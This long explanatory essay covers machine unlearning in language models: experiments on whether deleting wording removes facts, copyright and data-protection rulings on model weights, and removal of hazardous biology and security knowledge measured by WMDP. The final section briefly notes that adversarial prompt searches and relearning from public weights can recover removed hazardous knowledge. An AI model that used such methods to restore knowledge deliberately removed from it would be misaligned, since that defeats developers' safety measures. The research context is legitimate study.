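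ESD-x changes the weights, but the only prompt it trains on is the artist's name. The change might also affect prompts that describe the style without naming the artist, since they pass through the same layers, but the training target doesn't require this. One reason to test it is that image generators still drew dining tables after the concept "furniture" was removed.

Someone who objects to strangers getting imitations by typing a name may be satisfied once the name stops working, even though the model can still produce the style from a description. Even a model retrained without the relevant work might be able to do this. If a user pasted a page of Venn's memoir into the prompt and asked for another page in the same style, a capable language model could probably write one without ever having trained on her work.

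## Whether deleting the wording leaves the idea

A model can keep Mara Venn's style after a developer removes her name, and it may seem just as obvious that it can keep her ideas after a developer removes her sentences. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A model learns most ideas from many texts.
2. What it learns from varied texts does not depend on any one wording.
3. A removal aimed at particular wordings changes only those wordings.

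Therefore the idea survives.

"Idea" here covers both facts and concepts. If a thousand reviews and interviews mention that Venn's father was a florist, a model that can no longer reproduce "My father sold flowers, badly, on the corner of Dock Street" should still be able to output his occupation.

The argument works well when developers delete texts from the training data and train a new model. It works less well when they edit an existing model, because the edit often changes more than the targeted wording.

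### One document or a thousand

Suppose a thousand documents, including the memoir, identify the father as a florist, but only the memoir mentions that he worked on Dock Street. Deleting the memoir before training removes one of the thousand mentions of his occupation and the only mention of the address. The new model should still be able to state that he was a florist, but not where he worked.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DUSK*, ran a small version of this experiment. They had GPT-4 invent 120 professors, with 20 questions and answers about each, covering details such as birthplace, office number and favourite theorem. They then wrote five documents in different genres, including an interview, a career timeline and a listicle. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 professors of its own. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama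 3 8B on all five documents and another on only four. The scores measure how far the models' answers overlap with the correct ones, from 0 to 100:

| Questions about | Trained on five documents | Trained on four |
|---|---|---|
| Professors found only in the deleted document | 83.8 | 5.2 |
| Professors found in all five documents | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| Professors found in only one of the other four | 88.7 | 84.8 |

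Deleting the document removed nearly everything that appeared only there, but almost nothing that the other documents repeated. Four sources were enough for a fact to survive.

Pictures can preserve an idea in the same way. The image generator CommonCanvas learned to draw something like Mickey Mouse from visitors' photographs. Bogen and colleagues treat it as equivalent to a retrained baseline, so the character survived even retraining, the strictest form of removal available.

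Models may well learn most ideas from many texts, but they don't learn the contents of a private letter or a medical file that way. Deleting the one document that contains such a fact usually deletes the fact too, unless the model can infer it from something else.

### Learning a fact from several wordings

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* compared models that learned the same fact from one wording with models that learned it from several. On one dataset, which has 862 facts about 100 invented people, some models trained on a single sentence for each fact, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." Others trained on three paraphrases. The researchers then measured the probability each model gave to the missing name or detail in a sentence.

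Models fitted the training sentences about equally well whether they were trained on one wording or three. For Llama 2 7B, the average probability of these sentences was 0.95 after training on one wording and 0.92 after three. For sentences with new wording, it was 0.47 after one and 0.68 after three. The gain was smaller on questions about TOFU's invented authors, where the average probability of the whole answer rose from 0.12 to 0.16. These results are consistent with those from FictionalQA, where models gained least from repeated fact sheets.

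Variety in the training text therefore makes a fact less dependent on any one wording, but the experiments showed no sign that it makes the fact harder to remove. The researchers tried gradient ascent and task vectors, a method that overtrains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights. They compared how much target knowledge each model lost for a given loss of other knowledge. Models trained on paraphrases did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons. However, many of the differences were small, and half of the comparisons used a measure that also scores these models higher for knowing more at the start.

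A possible explanation is that a model trained on varied wordings uses the same internal association for all of them, so an edit aimed at one wording weakens the others too. A model trained on one wording may have a strong memory of the sentence and a weaker, partly separate memory of the fact. The experiments didn't examine the models' internals, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the second premise counts against the third, because the less an idea depends on any one wording, the harder it should be to edit one wording without affecting the idea.

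### Whether an edit stays with its target

The same experiments show that removing some facts can also remove others. Some models learned the facts from encyclopedia-style paragraphs about a person, and the researchers then tried to remove a few facts from each paragraph. Selectivity scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.61, and most were close to 0.5, the score at which a model loses target facts and other facts at the same rate.

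Selectivity improved by 0.09 to 0.14 when the training paragraphs stated each fact in its own sentence. It also improved, though usually by less, when the researchers removed everything about a person instead of selected facts. Selectivity therefore depended partly on how the training text grouped the facts, which a developer can't change after training.

Jeung and colleagues found a similar lack of selectivity when they applied nine unlearning methods to the model trained on all five documents. They stopped each method once the score for professors found in only one of the other documents fell below 70. Four of the methods gave these results:

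| Model | Facts found only in the target document | Facts shared by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 |

Most of the nine methods made the model much worse at continuing the target document in its original words, but they also left many facts that should have disappeared and damaged many that should have stayed. TAU, which applies gradient ascent to the best-memorized passages and then subtracts a task vector, suppressed the original wording most. Scores for facts with one source and facts with five both fell to about a third of their original level, so TAU did not distinguish between them.

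Some of the surviving facts may owe their survival to the way unlearning moves probability from a suppressed answer to its rivals, which may include paraphrases. Suppose a model answers a question about Venn's father in one of three ways:

| Answer | Before | After suppressing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| "He was a florist." | 0.5 | 0 |
| "He sold flowers." | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "He was a baker." | 0.2 | 0.4 |

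In this made-up case the other answers keep their proportions, and the total probability of a correct answer falls only from 0.8 to 0.6.

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers from a model before unlearning and found that the most probable ones were also the closest in meaning to the target answer. NPO made these answers more probable as it suppressed the target, which they call the squeezing effect. One target answer was that an invented author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." Its probability fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the model then answered, "She mainly writes in English." This example is weak by itself because English would be a reasonable guess for any author. On average, though, the answers after NPO were much closer in meaning to the targets than a retrained model's answers were.

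This is compatible with the finding that an edit aimed at one wording also weakens others, because the two experiments varied different things. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* put the same missing word into different sentences, where lowering its probability in one can lower it in the rest. Li and colleagues compared different answers to the same question, which compete for probability, so lowering one can raise the others. The same edit may therefore make a fact less accessible through new questions while making its paraphrases more likely in reply to the original question.

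### Scoring words and facts on the same text

MUSE, a benchmark from 2024, was an early attempt to measure recitation and factual knowledge on one body of text. Its news section uses BBC articles collected after August 2023. Methods unlearn the text of the articles, and testers then check separately whether the model can continue an article and whether it can answer questions about it. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, report these results:

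| Model | Reciting the target articles | Facts in the target articles | Knowledge that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.89 | 64.43 | 55.52 |
| Retrained | 20.16 | 31.70 | 56.02 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 32.49 | 34.81 | 46.03 |
| NPO | 29.14 | 32.90 | 46.51 |
| RMU | 38.61 | 50.88 | 49.62 |
| SimNPO | 46.08 | 60.43 | 50.10 |
| Task vector | 77.42 | 58.76 | 47.94 |
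| EASE | 13.08 | 32.31 | 49.85 |

The retrained model scored about half as high as the original on the facts, so only the difference between the two models reflects what the articles contributed. SimNPO closed 31% of the gap between the models for recitation and 12% for facts. This fits the prediction that deleting the wording leaves the idea, although SimNPO didn't remove much of either.

NPO does not fit the prediction. It closed 76% of the gap for recitation and 96% for facts, even though its forget set contained only the articles' wording. Part of this may reflect a general decline, since the score for knowledge that should stay fell by 9 points. But the score for the target facts fell by more than 31 points, so most of that loss was specific to the articles, and the third premise is false for this edit.

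EASE, Cong and colleagues' method, came close to the retrained model on facts and recited even less text. It trains two small assistant models, one on the forget set plus similar texts that should stay, and the other on only those similar texts. During generation, it subtracts the first assistant's scores from the main model's and adds the second's. Because the main model's weights don't change, EASE shows that a developer can suppress both the wording and the facts in the output, but not that the developer can remove them from the weights.

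A questionnaire about the articles can't cover everything a model might have learned from them. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at new text derived from the forget set. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a collection of fantasy novels, then used NPO to unlearn one that was too recent for the model to have seen before fine-tuning. They took sentences from fan fiction about that novel and scored them with a membership test, which uses a model's token probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. The less a sentence resembled the novel in the model's internal representations, the less thoroughly unlearned it appeared. This isn't very surprising, because many sentences in fan fiction contain nothing from the original novel, and there is no reason for unlearning the novel to affect them.

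For a more controlled test, they generated derived sentences automatically:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set.
2. Generate text from each sentence in the forget set and rephrase it several times. Favour words that the fine-tuned copy finds likely, and steer the text's internal representation away from those of the forget set.
3. Keep only fluent sentences that are far from the forget set and that the fine-tuned copy finds clearly more probable than the original model does.

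The researchers applied seven metrics to 18 unlearned models. In 61.1% of cases, a metric's averages for the derived sentences and the forget set differed by more than half a standard deviation. The derived sentences mostly appeared less thoroughly unlearned than the forget set.

These results suggest that the effect of a removal weakens with distance from the target text, but they reveal less about which ideas survive. Fine-tuning on a fantasy novel also raises the probability of sentences that share only its genre or style, so some of the derived sentences may carry the novel's style but none of its facts. Jia and colleagues also had no retrained model for comparison, because they considered one too expensive, so nobody can tell how those sentences would have scored in a model never trained on the novel.

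Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, asked whether unlearning changes the parts of a question that a model relies on. They removed one token of the question at a time and measured the effect on the answer:

contribution of a token = log p(answer | full question) − log p(answer | question without the token)

For answers of several tokens, they averaged the log-probabilities. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the question's keywords. They compared these before and after unlearning, using six methods, and counted how often the keywords stayed largely the same:

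| Material | Model still answers correctly | Model no longer answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| News | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| Harry Potter books | 49.6% | 28.2% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 24.3% | 18.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works mainly by disrupting the model's attention to keywords. Their comparison of keywords before and after unlearning is partly circular, however, because they identified the later keywords from the answer the model gave afterwards. For example, one model's answer for the pay rise that nurses in Scotland had accepted changed from 6.5% to 7%. Different keywords may support the new answer, whatever caused it to change.

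They also found that drawing attention to the original keywords in the prompt restored some of the lost answers without changing the weights. This is better evidence that some facts survived and that the edit only weakened the links from the questions to those facts.

### Whether erasing an idea erases its wordings

The converse of this argument doesn't always hold, because a model that has lost an idea may still reproduce sentences expressing it. A person who has forgotten what Venn's father did would have trouble quoting her on the subject, but people can recite a prayer in a language they don't understand, and a language model can reproduce a passage whose facts it can't use.

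The MUSE results suggest that factual knowledge can disappear before recitation does. After NPO, the model scored only 1.2 points above the retrained baseline on the facts in the articles, but 9 points above it on reciting them. Gradient difference produced the same pattern, with gaps of about 3 and 12 points. The model could still reproduce some of the articles' wording, although its answers showed little more knowledge of them than those of a model never trained on them. This doesn't prove that the ideas were gone, because the questions may have missed facts that the model could still express in some other way.

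The task vector result is weak evidence about erasing a particular idea, even though it looks more dramatic, because the method seems to have made the model worse at answering questions in general. The score for the target facts fell while recitation rose from 57.89 to 77.42, but the score for knowledge the model should have kept fell even more.

A model trained without any of the texts that express an idea may still be able to reproduce a sentence from them by piecing it together from texts about other things. This happens with sentences that follow a template a website repeats for thousands of surnames. A developer who wants to remove both an idea and its wordings has to test for each separately.

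### What the forget set decides

Suppose Venn's publisher wants a model to stop copying her memoir, and Venn wants the model to forget her family. Both might send the developer the same file. If the developer uses that file as the forget set and keeps all other settings fixed, the algorithm will change the model in the same way for both requests.

To treat the requests differently, the developer has to choose different examples. The publisher's forget set could contain exact passages from the memoir, with paraphrases of the same facts in the retain set. Venn's forget set would need those paraphrases too, along with questions about her family. Even before the developer picks a method, the choice of examples largely determines whether the algorithm targets wording, facts or a whole subject.

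Li and colleagues offer one way to target a fact more than a particular wording of it. They sample the model's most confident answers to each question and add them to the forget set, so that suppressing one answer doesn't just make a paraphrase more likely. When used to remove 5% of the TOFU authors from Llama 3.1 8B, this raised a combined score for forgetting and general usefulness from 0.53 with NPO to 0.60, compared with 0.62 for the retrained model.

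Adding more wordings can also remove too much. Cong and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error. Let ρ be the probability that a retrained model gives to a set of answers, and suppose that an unlearning method forces their total probability down to at most α, which is smaller than ρ. Then:

distance from the retrained model ≥ ρ − α

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of answers. For example, a model retrained without the memoir might still assign a probability of 0.7 to answers saying that Venn's father was a florist, because the reviews were in its training data. A method that holds the total probability of those answers to 0.05 will produce a model at least 0.65 away from the retrained one. That difference is an error if the aim is to undo the effect of one document, but it may be what the developer wants if the aim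 is to protect Venn's family.

The training objective also affects what disappears. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried to reduce toxic language with an objective similar to RMU, a method designed to remove hazardous knowledge, but toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They then trained probes to find a direction associated with toxicity at each of several layers, and an objective that suppressed those directions cut toxicity by 6–24%. Toxicity depends partly on how something is said, so an objective suited to removing facts worked poorly even with a good set of toxic examples.

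Even a request about wording alone can be hard to turn into a forget set, because one text can be spread across many documents. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found pieces of the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. Across the sources they examined, its lyrics appeared in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. A text can also contain older writing. A recent song by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so part of its text was in the training data before the song existed.

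Jha and colleagues tried to make models stop reciting 50 songs and books without affecting other works. They built forget sets by searching a training corpus for related text by keyword or exact match. For comparison, they also used the passages they would later test the models on. The table gives the reduction in recitable passages, averaged over three models, with the 50 works before the slash and other works after it. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the target words.

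| Forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| Exact-match search | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| The test passages | 100% / 84.9% | 100% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

The same forget set could have almost no effect with one method and a nearly complete effect with another. No combination of forget set and method was selective. Even when UNDIAL trained on exactly the right passages, the models could no longer recite most of the passages from other works either. Jha and colleagues suspect that the works share supporting text in the training data. Their test may exaggerate this overlap, because the models had to recite only 100 characters at a time, about half the usual length, and short phrases are more likely to occur in several songs.

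The models retained factual knowledge of the works much better than the wording. The benchmark has 12,088 questions about the contents of all its songs and books, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. Training the models with UNDIAL on the test passages lowered average accuracy on these questions by 2.6 percentage points and hardly changed general ability. With the same passages, SimNPO lowered average accuracy by 9.6 points, mostly because one model, Qwen3 8B, lost 21.9 points. UNDIAL therefore removed wording while leaving most of the ideas, as the argument implies, but the removal extended far beyond the 50 works in the request.

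## What copyright and data protection law require to be removed

If the developer refused both requests, Venn's publisher could sue for copyright infringement and Venn could complain under data protection law. Neither law divides content into text, facts, concepts and style. A removal that passes a researcher's test may therefore take out less than a court requires, or far more than the law protects.

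### Expression and ideas

Copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas and facts in it. Anyone may write that Mara Venn's father sold flowers, and her publisher can object only if they copy the way she tells it.

Expression covers more than exact words. Scharrenberg and Sun read EU law as also protecting plot structure, characters, narrative voice and the selection and arrangement of incidents. If a model rewrote a novel scene by scene, keeping the characters and the order of events but changing every sentence, a test for verbatim text would find nothing, yet the novelist would probably have a good claim. If the model took only the premise that an orphaned boy learns wizardry at a secret school, the novelist would have no claim, because a premise is an idea.

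A copyright claim over the Harry Potter books covers more than their wording but much less than the whole subject. Removing the whole subject from a model would also remove reviews, literary criticism and the publication dates, none of which the law forbids a model to produce. Details of the story are harder to classify as fact or expression. A father's occupation is a fact in a memoir but an invention in a novel, and a text that repeated enough of a novel's inventions could be copying its expression.

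### Substantial similarity

Courts in the United States ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in their expression. Bogen and colleagues describe the common tests for this as subjective and argue that no program can apply them comprehensively. One reason is that copying a feature such as a colour scheme might be a problem with one picture but not with another. A method that stops a model from drawing one protected image of Mickey Mouse may not stop it from drawing something too similar to another one.

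Whether a copy infringes also depends on facts outside the two works. US law allows some copying as fair use, for instance in a parody, and courts consider the purpose of the copy and its effect on the market for the original. An unlearning algorithm has no access to that information.

Counting shared words would miss a reworded novel and flag a passage from the King James Bible that anyone may copy. Scharrenberg and Sun's PSALM tests could detect the reworded novel, and some of them check for parody, pastiche, quotation and stock scenes. Lawyers have not yet validated the scores.

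Comparing a model with a baseline retrained without the plaintiff's work doesn't prove whether that work caused the model's output. Independent creation is a defence to infringement, so if the retrained model produced the same output, a developer could argue that the work wasn't the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies or derivative works may remain in the training data, as visitors' photographs of Mickey Mouse did for CommonCanvas. A different output doesn't prove that the work was the cause either, since two models trained on identical data can differ by chance.

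### Whether a model's weights can be a copy

Courts in London and Munich reached opposite results on this question a week apart, in November 2025.

In the Munich case, *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers sued over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?" Without searching the web, it reproduced large parts of the lyrics, with some changes. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular training texts and only reflect patterns learned from all of them.

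The regional court, LG München I, rejected that argument in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). Its reasoning has three steps:

1. Under German law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that people can perceive, either directly or with technical aids.
2. The form of the fixation doesn't matter. An MP3 file discards part of a recording and still counts as a copy, and some JPEG files scatter a picture's information throughout the file. Nobody has to point to the place in the weights where a lyric is stored.
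3. The models can generate token sequences that recognizably reproduce the lyrics, and simple prompts made them visible. The models therefore contain copies.

OpenAI also relied on an EU exception that lets people copy works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns and trends. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copying needed to prepare training data. It also accepted that a model may take in word choice, range of expression and repetition, which the court classed as mere information. But it held that memorizing whole lyrics went beyond analysis. The judges added that the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all if developers can't prevent memorization with current techniques.

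The court separately prohibited reproducing the lyrics in the models and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. Each violation can cost up to €250,000. A reliable output filter could satisfy the second prohibition but not the first, which concerns the weights.

The judges also said that a copy exists even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. They didn't need this point to decide the case, and they cite a legal commentary that disagrees. If the point stands, training a model to refuse requests for a lyric wouldn't remove the copy, and neither would an edit that a little further training can reverse. The judges set no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether a passage still counts as a copy if the model would produce it only once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

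The London case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the rulings, quotes the English judge's conclusion that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". The judge accepted expert evidence that the model learns statistical patterns. The weights take up 3.44 gigabytes and the training images about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as much.

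That ratio shows that the weights can't hold all the images, but they could hold a few. Getty had neither alleged nor proved that the model had memorized any of its copyrighted works, although the judge accepted that memorization can happen, for example with watermarks that appear on many pictures. Taylor Wessing conclude that the two courts' approaches are comparable and the outcomes differ because of the evidence. The evidence explains much of the difference but not necessarily all of it, because an English court faced with a memorized picture would still have to decide whether weights that can regenerate it "store" it. The Munich judges treated the mechanism as irrelevant.

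The English ruling did not decide whether training on protected works inside the UK infringes copyright, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* points out. Getty did win a limited trade mark claim over watermarks in the generated pictures.

### Appeals and later rulings

Both judgments went to appeal. The published text of the Munich judgment lists an appeal to the city's higher regional court but gives no date for its decision. Getty was due to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

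The Munich court extended its position to music in *GEMA v Suno* (LG München I, 2026), ordering the developer of a song generator to stop storing five compositions and the chorus of a sixth in its models' parameters. GEMA's testers had entered each song's lyrics, title and genre but no melody, and the generator produced recordings that the court treated as adaptations of the originals. The testers entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another, and GEMA says it picked the recordings that showed the infringement most clearly. As in the OpenAI case, the order covers the model and its outputs separately. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges again compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, and argues that the ruling directly contradicts *Getty*.

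US courts have paid more attention to training and outputs than to weights. In *Kadrey v Meta* (June 2025), an expert couldn't get any of Meta's Llama models to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. Meta had trained the models not to recite certain text. This helped its defence because the judge treated recitation as evidence about harm to the book market and didn't consider whether the weights were copies.

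Editing a finished model would help less if the infringement lies in the training itself, because it can't undo a copy that the developer made beforehand. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on Thomson Reuters' material, as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026).

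The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the question about weights soon. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher's news articles. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the articles. He says some of his views on those questions are provisional. The opinion isn't binding, and the judges had not ruled when EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026) reported the opinion on 3 November.

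The rest of the case is about articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web to answer a question. According to the summary of the opinion in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), an answer can infringe if it lets readers skip the article, but the facts remain free to use. Unlearning can't remedy this, because the text comes from the web, not from the model's weights.

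### Style as such

Copyright doesn't give authors a general right to stop others from writing like them. The Munich court took a similar view when it treated word choice and repetition as free information. In the Suno case, the testers asked for "80s, Synth pop", but GEMA sued over particular compositions, not the genre.

Scharrenberg and Sun nevertheless list stylistic choices among the things that EU law protects. The two positions are compatible if the law protects style only as part of the expression of a particular work. "My aunt kept bees, resentfully, behind the chapel" borrows only Venn's style, so it should be lawful. "My father sold roses, poorly, at the corner of Dock Street" keeps the structure and content of her sentence and changes a few words. A long passage that copied her this closely would probably infringe. Copyright law therefore wouldn't require a developer to remove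 Venn's style altogether, but removing only her exact sentences might not be enough.

### The right to erasure

Data protection law covers information about an identifiable person in any wording, so Venn's request concerns facts. The law seldom requires the removal of everything about her, because Article 17 of the GDPR has exceptions, including some for the public interest.

If Article 17 does apply to trained models, which is still disputed, the remedy depends on the complaint. Bogen and colleagues separate two.

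The first complaint is that a company used someone's data without a valid basis such as consent. Deleting the examples and retraining would resolve this complaint, but suppressing outputs might do nothing to address it. The new model might even be allowed to infer things about the person, as long as it did so from data the company was entitled to use. Finding the examples is difficult, however. If someone asks a company to delete pictures of her, it has to decide whether that includes family photographs and pictures with her in the background.

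The second complaint is that the model reveals the information. A 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice suggests that suppression might be enough to address this. It required Google to remove certain links from the results that people in EU countries see when they search for a person's name, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Google's measures had to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" access to the links through such a search. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge a chatbot's safeguards similarly, by what is reasonable and by how hard it is to extract the information. That standard suits a company that runs its own chatbot better than it suits downloadable models, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

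Deadlines also favour suppression. California gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, which can be extended to 90. That is enough time to delete a row from a database, but hardly enough to retrain a large model for each request. Some laws allow for cases where deletion would take disproportionate effort. But a regulator can also seek the destruction of the whole model, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement.

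Inferred facts, such as an illness guessed from similar people's records, complicate both remedies. California's privacy regulators treat inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of a consumer. The business can delete a guess it has stored, but there is no record to delete if the model merely has the ability to make the guess. Bogen and colleagues consider suppression the more suitable remedy in that case. Removing the ability could mean removing facts about other people, as in the example of Camila's family.

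### What would satisfy each demand

The answers below assume that the person demanding removal has a valid claim. The answers on data protection are the least certain because they rest more on analogy than on rulings about language models.

| Demand | What has to go | Could suppressing outputs be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reciting a text | The wording, including lightly altered versions | Yes, if it works reliably |
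| Stop keeping a copy in the model | The wording, from the weights | Not under the Munich rulings; the English ruling found no copy to remove |
| Stop copying a character or plot | The expression of a particular work, in any wording | In principle, but no program can recognize every case |
| Stop imitating a style | Usually nothing | The question seldom arises |
| Stop using personal data without consent | The training examples and their influence | No |
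| Stop revealing personal information | The facts in any wording, and perhaps inferences | Possibly, with safeguards in proportion to the risk |
| Correct a false statement about a person | The false fact, with a true one in its place | No, because the model also has to give the right answer |

The last demand, correction, is the closest match to model editing. Virginia's privacy law, for example, includes a right to correction. Bogen and colleagues suggest retraining on corrected data. An edit such as ROME would take much less compute, but it could leave the model's answers to related questions unchanged.

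Even where suppression is enough, the developer may have to keep the material it is trying to hide. A filter that blocks Susan's phone number needs some record of the number, so her request to hide it can conflict with her request to delete it. Similarly, a filter usually has to be trained on pictures of Spiderman to recognize him.

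## Removing hazardous knowledge after training

Developers sometimes choose to remove content because it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. No court or regulator specifies what to remove in these cases, so developers have to decide what makes the model dangerous.

### The level at which the danger lies

Suppose a bakery wants to release a model that can't help anyone copy its signature loaf. Removing the text of the recipe card, the most obvious target, often leaves the facts in the model, and people can bake from those without the exact wording.

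The bakery could instead remove a single fact, such as the oven temperature. This helps only if the model can't infer the temperature, and it probably can, because similar loaves bake at similar temperatures. By contrast, a model that has lost the combination of a particular safe can't recover it from general information about locks, because the combination doesn't follow from any other fact.

Removing everything the model knows about breadmaking would also remove the knowledge it could use to estimate the temperature, but it would make the model useless to home bakers.

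The last candidate is the ability to carry out the procedure or guide someone else through it. This includes putting the steps in order, noticing that the dough is too wet and explaining why a loaf collapsed. A model could know every quantity on the recipe card and still be bad at this. If a model understands yeast and flour, it might help a novice bake a similar loaf without ever having seen the card.

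For hazards that take skilled work, most of the danger probably comes from this ability, since a user who lacks only a fact can often look it up. Facts like the combination to a safe are the exception. An ability is hard to write down as a forget set, so researchers mostly remove facts or fields and assume that the ability will go too.

### The WMDP benchmark

The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published alongside the method that became RMU. It has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

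WMDP's questions leave out the most dangerous facts, because a public list of them would itself be dangerous. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to a hazard, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. For the bakery, they would cover the type of dough and oven but not the secret recipe. Removing the knowledge that WMDP tests should also weaken a model's knowledge of the facts that the questions leave out.

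Li and colleagues checked this assumption using 122 biology questions they had set aside while writing the benchmark because they were too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on these questions before and after unlearning, and both times accuracy was similar to that on the public biology questions. Unlearning therefore also affected answers to questions outside the public benchmark, although these questions had the same format and came from the same project.

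According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge it would need to help with an attack. But a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Similarly, a model that can pick the right oven temperature from four options may not know how to rescue a failing loaf.

A low score after unlearning is weaker evidence that a model lacks knowledge than a low score in an ordinary model. Unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to process a topic's vocabulary, so that it fails on any question containing those words. The usual scoring method also takes the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer, so the model can't reason before answering.

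### Scores after removal

Gandikota and colleagues compared RMU with their own method, ELM, which trains a model to write about a subject as a novice would. The table shows accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | Computer security | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
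| Zephyr 7B | None | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | None | 82.7% | 61.8% | 80.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | ELM | 33.1% | 27.1% | 78.4% |

Assuming a model guesses whenever it can't answer a question, the original Zephyr could answer about 53% of the biology questions without guessing, and RMU reduced that to about 7%. Llama could still answer about 28% after RMU and about 10% after ELM. The computer security results are less impressive than they look, because the original Zephyr could answer only about a quarter of those questions without guessing.

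RMU's success on Zephyr doesn't carry over well to newer models. Atil and colleagues combined hazardous and general knowledge into one score from 0 to 1, which is high only if a model has lost its hazardous knowledge and kept its general knowledge. RMU raised the score of Mistral 7B, the model from which Zephyr was made, from 0.28 to 0.40. But it left Llama 3.1 8B at 0.29 and Qwen 2.5 7B at 0.30, and raised Olmo 3 7B only from 0.27 to 0.28. Atil and colleagues' own variant of RMU did better on three of the four models but scored 0.00 on Llama, which implies that the model's general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. UUE, a method from *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, achieved lower WMDP scores than RMU on Zephyr and the small model Phi-1.5, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

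An average over all the MMLU subjects can hide damage to subjects close to the removed knowledge. When Li and colleagues applied the early version of RMU to Zephyr, scores in college biology and college computer science held up, but scores in virology and computer security fell sharply, even though the questions in those two subjects are introductory and harmless. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, so the training did nothing to preserve elementary virology. They had also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and security texts, but these worked less well, possibly because they retaught the model some of what it was meant to lose.

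The edits also make a model's writing less fluent. To measure this, Gandikota and colleagues had Zephyr answer WMDP questions freely and calculated the perplexity of the answers under a different model. Perplexity was 6.0 for the original model, 10.9 after ELM and 24.8 after RMU. In one sample, the ELM model answered a technical question about vaccine development with a confused remark about viruses, then called the subject too dangerous to pursue.

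### Whether the knowledge leaves the weights

Early tests suggested that the removal was deep. Linear probes of the models edited by Li and colleagues did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts got the original 34-billion-parameter Yi model to answer two test questions in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the edited model after 2,500 steps. But Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method didn't stop models with public weights from relearning the knowledge.

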